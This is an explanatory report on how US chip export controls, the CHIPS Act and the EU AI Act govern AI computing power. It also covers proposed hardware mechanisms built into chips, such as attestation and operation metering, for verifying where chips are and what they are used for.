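# Controls Built into AI Chips, US Export Rules and the EU AI Act

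## What do these laws regulate, and why do chips matter to them?

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. The industry also calls these chips accelerators, or GPUs, after the graphics processing units from which they developed. The United States restricts who may obtain the most powerful AI chips. The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems according to their intended use, and the largest AI models according to how much computation went into training them, but it does not regulate chips. Neither the US nor the EU has a reliable technical way to check where a chip is or what it is computing, and many researchers have proposed building such checks into the chips.

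The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, though discussions of chip controls often confuse the two. A system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk. High-risk systems are subject to conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold or used. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training computation applies to general-purpose models. A developer whose model crosses it does not need a conformity assessment for that model, but medical software may need one however little computation went into it. The Act does not require controls inside chips.

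### Chips, clusters and FLOP

Very few chips are AI chips in the sense that matters to regulators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for high-end data-centre processors aimed at AI work. As of 2023, such chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Rules aimed at them can therefore leave phones, cars and household electronics alone. The category's boundary is less clear, because some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service.

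A single chip cannot train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them over fast networks into a cluster that works as one machine. They usually keep the cluster in one data centre because communication over longer distances is slower. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business announced. Each eight-chip unit draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. O'Gara and colleagues report that frontier developers have since moved to clusters of more than 100,000 H100s.

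A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and the AI Act's threshold applies to this total. The total is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The US export rules use a measure of this second kind.

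Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used both measures. It required US companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the order's model threshold. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Real training takes longer, because chips never run at their full rated speed throughout. A new order revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

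### Four instruments

US export controls restrict who gets chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Its October 2022 rules, which it updated a year later, barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. They also covered the equipment and software that China would need to make comparable chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, such controls are meant to slow rivals' technological progress, especially their military progress. BIS has revised the rules since, but its basic method is still to define controlled chips by their performance and require an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given destination or user, or for a given use.

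The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes companies that build chip factories in the United States and attaches conditions to the money. Those conditions bind only companies that accept an award, while export controls bind anyone who ships a controlled chip. The EU's own Chips Act is also a subsidy law, and neither act governs who may buy a finished chip. Sastry and colleagues put the support under each act at about $50 billion.

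The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk under the AI Act. A system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety check under EU product law. It can also qualify if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Neither route depends on the amount of compute used, so a small program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a chatbot built on a very large model may not be. Some listed systems are exempt because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

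Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must carry out the conformity assessment, and for most Annex III uses it does so through internal checks, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page shows. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the instructions, monitor its operation and assign a person to oversee it.

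None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late.

The general-purpose track covers models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Providers must document these models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must also assess and reduce that risk,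 report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can put a model that falls below the threshold in the same class. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the Commission must also amend the threshold when advances in algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and the threshold is now under review. The classification rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page.

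One product can fall under both tracks. If a software company builds a hiring tool on another company's large model, the model's developer must meet the general-purpose duties and the software company must meet the high-risk ones. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), when one company makes both the model and the tool, supervision is now generally the job of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

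The AI Act comes closest to regulating hardware in its cybersecurity duty for models with systemic risk, which covers the provider's physical infrastructure but does not prescribe any device. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the Act sets the results that providers must achieve and leaves the technical means to standards and codes of practice. A provider could in principle use evidence from a chip to help show compliance, but is not required to do so.

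| Instrument | Object regulated | Who bears the duty | When it applies | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Exporters, and others who pass controlled items on | Before shipment or onward transfer | Chips outside the performance limits; the 2022–23 rules made exceptions for consumer chips |
| CHIPS Act of 2022 | Public money for chip factories | Companies that accept the money | From the award, while its conditions last | Companies that take no money; buyers and users of chips |
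| AI Act, high-risk systems | AI systems, by intended use or product type | Providers, and to a lesser degree deployers | Before sale or first use, then during use; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes; systems solely for scientific research; most pre-market research and testing |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | General-purpose models, with heavier duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The model's provider | When the model goes on the EU market, and afterwards; since August 2025 | Models solely for scientific research; research and development before release |

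The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor is involved. This wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. According to the explanatory Recital 24, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, military use also falls outside the Act when an army uses a system that was sold for civilian purposes. The military exclusion refers to AI systems, while the exclusion for scientific research refers to both systems and models. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU would therefore seem to keep its model duties even if some of its customers are armed forces.

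A major purpose of US export controls is to prevent foreign military use. Proof that a cluster was running a foreign army's targeting software could therefore be decisive for BIS, but the AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply to that software.

### Why policy settled on computing power

Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for governing AI through computing power, or compute. They argue that compute largely determines what the most advanced models can do, and that it is easier to control than anything else that goes into them.

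According to data from the research group Epoch, the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Performance per dollar improved much more slowly, doubling every two to two and a half years, so much of the growth came from developers spending more money on more chips. They had good reason to do so, because researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. The error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small positive constant, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. The laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will gain a particular skill.

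The second part of the case rests on four properties of compute. The first is that it is detectable. A large data centre can cover several football fields, needs permits and a major power connection, and is usually visible from above. But an inspector who found one would still need the owner's cooperation or some technical means of checking to tell AI training apart from other work.

Compute is also excludable. Two users cannot use the same processing capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can keep others off it by cutting the network connection or the power. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone who has downloaded a published paper can easily copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A government can refuse an export licence before a chip ships, but afterwards the buyer decides who uses it, and diversion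 (the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid) becomes hard to see from outside.

The third property, that compute is quantifiable, supports the US and EU rules in different ways. Officials can count chips and test their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, and enforcing an export rule takes little more than that. Applying the AI Act requires knowing the total compute used to train a model, which can't be found by inspecting idle hardware. Sastry and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of measurement and note that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardised.

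Finally, a handful of companies control the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the data-centre GPU design market. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government with influence over a few such companies can affect most of the world's supply, and a new function in one company's chips would spread as those chips are sold. This concentration is the property most likely to erode. Sastry and colleagues already pointed to a 7-nanometre chip made in China for Huawei phones, and some critics argue that export controls speed up China's move towards making its own chips.

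Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only the use of finished AI, as most product law does, would be inadequate for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, so copies are hard to find once someone has leaked or stolen the model. Some harms also spread well beyond the place where the model runs, as when a user circulates a pathogen design that the model produced. Training the largest models is rarer and easier to notice than running them, and regulators can prepare for it.

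Proponents of regulating AI through compute acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and a small specialised model can be dangerous while staying far below any threshold. These objections apply more strongly to the AI Act's use of a single number than to export controls, which aim to limit a rival's total capacity.

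Both sets of rules also depend on facts that regulators cannot yet check for themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that compute-based rules in the US and the EU have relied on figures that developers report about their own training, with no independent technical way to verify them. Export controls depend on someone being able to confirm who is using a chip after its sale and notice when it has moved through a third country, but they provide no way to do either.

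One proposed way to fill that gap is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) or its enclosure that reports, proves or limits how or where the chip is used. O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms that could verify a chip's location, how much computation a training run used, or which chips were connected during the run. Ansari sorts a wider set of 20 hardware-level measures, some of them outside the chip, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. The proposals differ greatly in how far they intrude on the owner. A location report by itself restricts nothing, but a chip operating licence would slow or stop the chip when it expired. Such a licence is a renewable cryptographic permission and is unrelated to an export licence.

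## What do US chip export controls and the CHIPS Act require?

US controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS applies to goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter first finds the entry on BIS's control list that matches the product. That entry, together with the destination, the recipient and the intended use, determines whether the shipment needs a licence. If it does and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application on its facts.

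Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and servers that contain them under entry 4A090. The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia, because the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment.

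### How a chip becomes controlled

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each of these counts as two operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

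Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, BIS uses the highest. BIS ignores advertised speeds that assume the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Under the original rule of October 2022, the control applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and legally sold them in China. BIS removed the connection-speed test in October 2023.

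With that test gone, a buyer might have replaced one forbidden chip with several smaller ones, each below the TPP limit. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only about 3,950 but the same density. The 2023 rule puts data-centre chips in the top category if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their density is at least 5.92, so all four would fall in that category.

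A designer can lower the density by spreading the circuits over more silicon, but this is expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need more than about 811 square millimetres of silicon (4,800 ÷ 5.92) to stay out of the top category. It would be about as large as an H100, with less than a third of the performance.

Neither measure accounts for memory. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China after the 2023 rule, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip is running a finished model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and that summer the government agreed to grant licences.

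### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

Under the October 2022 rule, a Chinese company could still try to receive controlled chips through a subsidiary in another country. The October 2023 rule addressed this by requiring a licence for shipments to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The remote access rule of November 2026 uses the same headquarters test. Below, "covered companies" means companies that meet this test.

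The headquarters test has stayed in force throughout, though some exporters seem to have doubted it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026. The guidance confirmed that a covered company needs a licence even when it receives the chips outside its home country.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chip exports worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of some models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Chipmakers and several allied governments objected. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply,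 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in place until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, qualifies, while Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not.

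The Federal Register text (2026) caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to US customers. Exporters must show that the sales will not take chips or factory capacity away from US buyers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips match the application. The recipient must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list any remote users based in China, Russia or any of six other places.

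Few H200s are now being sold under this policy. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### Renting chips: the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could still rent access to them. As Chinese imports of advanced chips fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to the National Law Review (2026). Many of the new data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. BIS's lawyers had long treated this service as outside the export rules.

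*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026, before the agency had considered public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule requires a licence for hardware when the party shipping or transferring it has "knowledge" that it will go to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips they can access. It does not ban renting. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. BIS will review applications case by case.

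The National Law Review worked out what the threshold means in hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low compared with the largest clusters, which have more than 100,000 H100s, and with the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. At full rated speed, 758 H100s running continuously would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. But TPP measures capacity, and the US rule doesn't limit how long a customer may use it. A company that rented 700 H100s for two years and ran them at 40% of their rated speed would stay below the US threshold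 but exceed the AI Act's, performing about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

BIS counts the access of all covered companies at a site together, so ten Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share workloads and resources over a network as though they were one facility. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough for data centres to count as linked, and suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to covered companies from the rest. A tenant that rented smaller amounts from several unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit at each.

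The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a data centre customer that has no Chinese owner but is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. Applying the rule correctly requires knowing whom the customer is working for as well as who the customer is.

#### Chips already in place

The licence requirement can also apply to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre starts to give covered companies access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though no hardware has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), anyone who possesses or is responsible for the chips can be liable, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Data centres abroad that belong to US companies are not exempt.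 Data centres inside the United States are not covered because chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without triggering this control.

Operators that were serving covered companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule does not define the "significant volume" of computing it refers to. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes 12 million TPP as a reasonable reading. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS does not identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift.

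#### Checking the customer's customers

BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and to be able to hand that information over. Those checks must cover whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Sellers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence.

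One exemption covers computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The chips are the same in both cases, so a data centre's eligibility depends on the software its customer runs.

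#### Five countries and the foundries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement applies to any quantity of chips and any intended use. When reviewing an application, BIS considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US officials. The United Arab Emirates comes under a separate, more favourable rule from July 2026.

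Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the new country licence, as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), each report must list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the transfer date. These reports could give BIS a fairly detailed record of where the chips first went, but suppliers do not have to provide regular updates on where the chips are now.

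The same rule tightens controls on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must already presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is from China or certain other countries. It did so because a company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and have them made abroad.

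### Does BIS have authority over computing services?

Law firms disagree with parts of BIS's account of its own powers. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The user sends data and gets results, while the chips stay where they are.

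BIS now describes the new control as a logical extension of the old ones. It can argue that the licence applies to hardware, and that US export law has long restricted what recipients may do with controlled goods. The argument is reasonable when a supplier is about to ship new chips to a data centre with Chinese tenants. It is weaker when chips have been running in Malaysia for two years and only the tenant changes, because the activity that then needs permission looks very much like a service. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a regime that requires licences "based on services provided through the use of items".

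BIS's past support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens the case that it already has authority over remote use. The bill would give BIS that power explicitly, and BIS apparently backed it because it thought it needed the power. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

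The sharpest dispute is over whether past rentals of computing power broke the October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country. BIS now says that those words always covered any data centre where a covered company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. An operator that rented most of its capacity to a Chinese customer in 2024, relying on BIS's published advice about cloud services, could therefore have broken the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier arrangements "contestable".

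The older control can also apply where the new one does not, because it depends on the tenant's share and has no minimum size. If a data centre rents 60 of its 100 H100s to a Chinese company, it is far below 12 million TPP, but the tenant's share is above 50%.

The courts may not settle these questions soon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rules, exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency's decisions in court, so the first real test could come when BIS tries to penalise someone. Officials within the government also seem to have disagreed about the rule. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign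 that agencies were split over whether to issue it.

### What the CHIPS Act asks of companies that take its money

Congress did not want companies to take CHIPS Act subsidies for US factories while expanding in China. A company that accepts an award must agree that for ten years it will not carry out any significant transaction that materially expands its chip production in a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea). TSMC signed its main award in November 2024, so its restriction runs until November 2034.

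In September 2023, the Commerce Department defined a material expansion of an advanced factory as one that adds clean rooms or other physical space and raises the plant's capacity by more than 5%. The rules are looser for older types of chip, which for processors means those made with 28-nanometre or older technology. A company may expand an existing plant for such chips by up to 10%. It may also build a new one if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in the host country.

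A second condition bars the recipient, while the award lasts, from knowingly carrying out joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the technology raises national-security concerns. Such entities include companies that the government of a country of concern owns or controls, as well as those on certain US sanctions and export lists. Both conditions are contractual, but if a recipient breaks either one, the Commerce Department can demand the full award back, which for the largest recipients would mean billions of dollars.

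The Act also created a tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025. Projects must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. A company that claims the credit and then makes a forbidden expansion within ten years must repay it.

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. The revised agreement dropped the construction milestones required for payment but kept limits on Intel's expansion in certain countries. The subsidies still affect construction. In December, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) named them as one cause of the growth in US chip manufacturing.

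These conditions bind the manufacturer and not the buyers of its chips, because they are part of the manufacturer's agreement with the Commerce Department about its factories, research and technology. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories, so it has no factory award to lose. A data centre in Malaysia that buys Nvidia's chips has made no promise to the Commerce Department under the CHIPS Act, even if TSMC made those chips in a subsidised plant in Arizona. If the data centre passes the chips on to a Chinese company, it may break the export rules, but TSMC keeps its subsidy.

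### The bills in the defence package

Congress is close to writing some of these export restrictions into law. Three bills are moving through Congress with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US military policy. They are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns the tracking of exported chips.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. BIS's current policy already presumes that it will refuse such sales, but BIS can change that policy, as it did for the H200, whereas it could not change a statute. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill, as first introduced in the House, would also require BIS to tell congressional committees at least 30 days before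 approving certain licences, and would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. A joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, so Congress could rarely block a licence that the administration was determined to approve.

The bill also includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added them. If they become law, they could settle much of the argument about BIS's authority from then on, but they would do less to support BIS's reading of what its 2023 rule had always meant.

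The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The United States would first negotiate with allies whose companies sell such equipment to China, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, and then impose its own controls on those companies' sales if necessary. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China. The current text would require them to get US permission to do so.

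As of 4 December 2026, none of the three bills was law. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July without comparable chip provisions, and negotiators then worked on a joint text. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include all three bills. Both chambers still have to pass the final package and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the package will probably pass, but chip provisions have been removed late in the process before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US buyers priority for advanced chips.

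### What BIS cannot see after the sale

BIS can establish a chip's TPP before it ships, because the figure can be calculated from the manufacturer's specifications and tested in a laboratory. The rest of the export control system depends on facts that can change after delivery, and BIS relies largely on companies' own documents to establish them.

For the five countries, the monthly reports record the destination and end user at the time of the transfer. If someone later moves the chips to another building or across a border, the earlier report does not change. An inspector could visit, but would first have to know there was a reason to. The exemption for US-headquartered companies is also based on the assumption that a chip delivered to such a company stays under its control.

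Applying the remote access rule requires even more information. To apply the 12 million TPP threshold, an operator has to add up the chips available to all covered companies, at its own site and any linked sites. It can probably count its own machines accurately, but it may not know who ultimately owns a customer that rents through a shell company, or whether a legitimate customer is passing results to someone else. The chip seller sees only the operator's account of its checks. BIS can demand those records, but the rule includes no independent technical measurement to compare them with.

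It is harder to establish what the chips are being used for. A recommender system and a language model can run on identical hardware, but only one is exempt. An operator may be unable to tell them apart without examining its customer's software, which many cloud contracts forbid. The January 2026 licences for China have the same problem. A laboratory confirms that each H200 is the chip described in the application, and after that the Chinese recipient is responsible for keeping unauthorised users off it.

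## What controls can be built into an AI chip?

AI chips could supply some of the evidence that BIS lacks after a sale. An H100 already contains many of the necessary parts, which Nvidia included to protect its customers. Several research groups have proposed adapting these parts or adding new circuits.

### What current chips already contain

Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. The keys are designed to stay inside the chip, so a message signed with a chip's key should come only from that chip. The H100 also has secure boot, which checks each time the chip starts that its firmware carries Nvidia's digital signature. Altered firmware fails the check. According to James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), public documents suggest that the H100 also has rollback protection, which prevents an owner from reinstalling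 older firmware with a known flaw.

Another part is a trusted execution environment, which protects code and data from the machine's operator. Nvidia markets this feature as "confidential computing". A hospital could use it to process patient records on a rented chip without exposing them to the cloud company. The H100 also has performance counters that record how many arithmetic operations it performs, how much data crosses its connections and how much power it draws.

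Many other devices have similar features. Apple's iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

These features protect a chip's users from outsiders and from one another. In export enforcement, however, the adversary is the chip's owner, who can open the machine and work on it undisturbed. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned in a 2024 report, which Ansari cites, that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

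### How a remote party checks an attestation

Suppose BIS wants to confirm that a chip in Malaysia is running approved firmware. The steps below follow the procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, but add a random number, a standard defence against someone replaying an old answer.

1. The chip holds a pair of matching keys. The private key stays in a security module on the chip, and BIS receives the public key in advance.
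2. BIS sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware at all. Ideally it does so inside the trusted execution environment, where the owner can't interfere.
4. The security module combines the fingerprint with the random number and signs both with the private key.
5. BIS uses the public key to check the signature. It then checks that the random number is the one it sent and that the fingerprint matches the approved firmware.

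If all the checks pass, BIS knows that a device holding that private key recently signed that measurement. BIS needs a separate check to learn where the chip is, and it can learn what the chip has been computing only if the approved firmware keeps a record. It also learns nothing about chips that never answer, so an operator with 10,000 chips could provide valid attestations for 8,000 and leave out the rest. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues also want a way to verify which chips make up a cluster.

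The procedure depends on the private key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could use another machine to produce false attestations in that chip's name. The record of Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment for ordinary processors, gives some reason for concern. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found ways around its protection.

Large training runs pose a further problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Until such protection covers a whole cluster, attestation is better suited to checking a task on one chip than a training run on thousands.

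### Counting operations

An attestation is more useful if the signed measurement includes the work the chip has done. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for regulators or rival states to check compliance with rules on large training runs. As Ansari describes it, the chip's firmware would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and compute its hash. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later collect logs from a sample of chips and test whether the logs fit the developer's account of the training.

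One way to test the account is to repeat short stretches of the training and check whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. This requires access to the model, which the hashes alone don't reveal. Cryptographic proofs that would avoid the need for access are too slow for large models, so Shavit suggested running the tests on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Shavit left the design of an efficient, provably secure protocol to future work.

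A simpler method is to count what the chip does. Kulp and colleagues listed several things that a meter could track, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy, and clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor). Petrie favoured clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with.

Clock cycles measure how long a chip has run, which can be a poor guide to how much arithmetic it has done. An H100 can perform about 8.5 × 10^19 16-bit operations in a day at its full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, it performs about 3.4 × 10^19, but a clock meter would record almost the same number of cycles. An inspector who converted cycles to operations at the full rate would overestimate the total by a factor of 2.5. A clock meter can therefore put an upper limit on the number of operations performed, but it is less useful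 for establishing whether a model has crossed an exact threshold.

No single chip's meter can reveal a large training run. At 40% of rated speed, 10^25 operations would take 10,000 H100s about 29 days. Someone has to add up the signed counts from every chip without counting the same work twice, attribute them to a particular model, and separate training from other computing. Ansari reports that classifiers using data such as power draw and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

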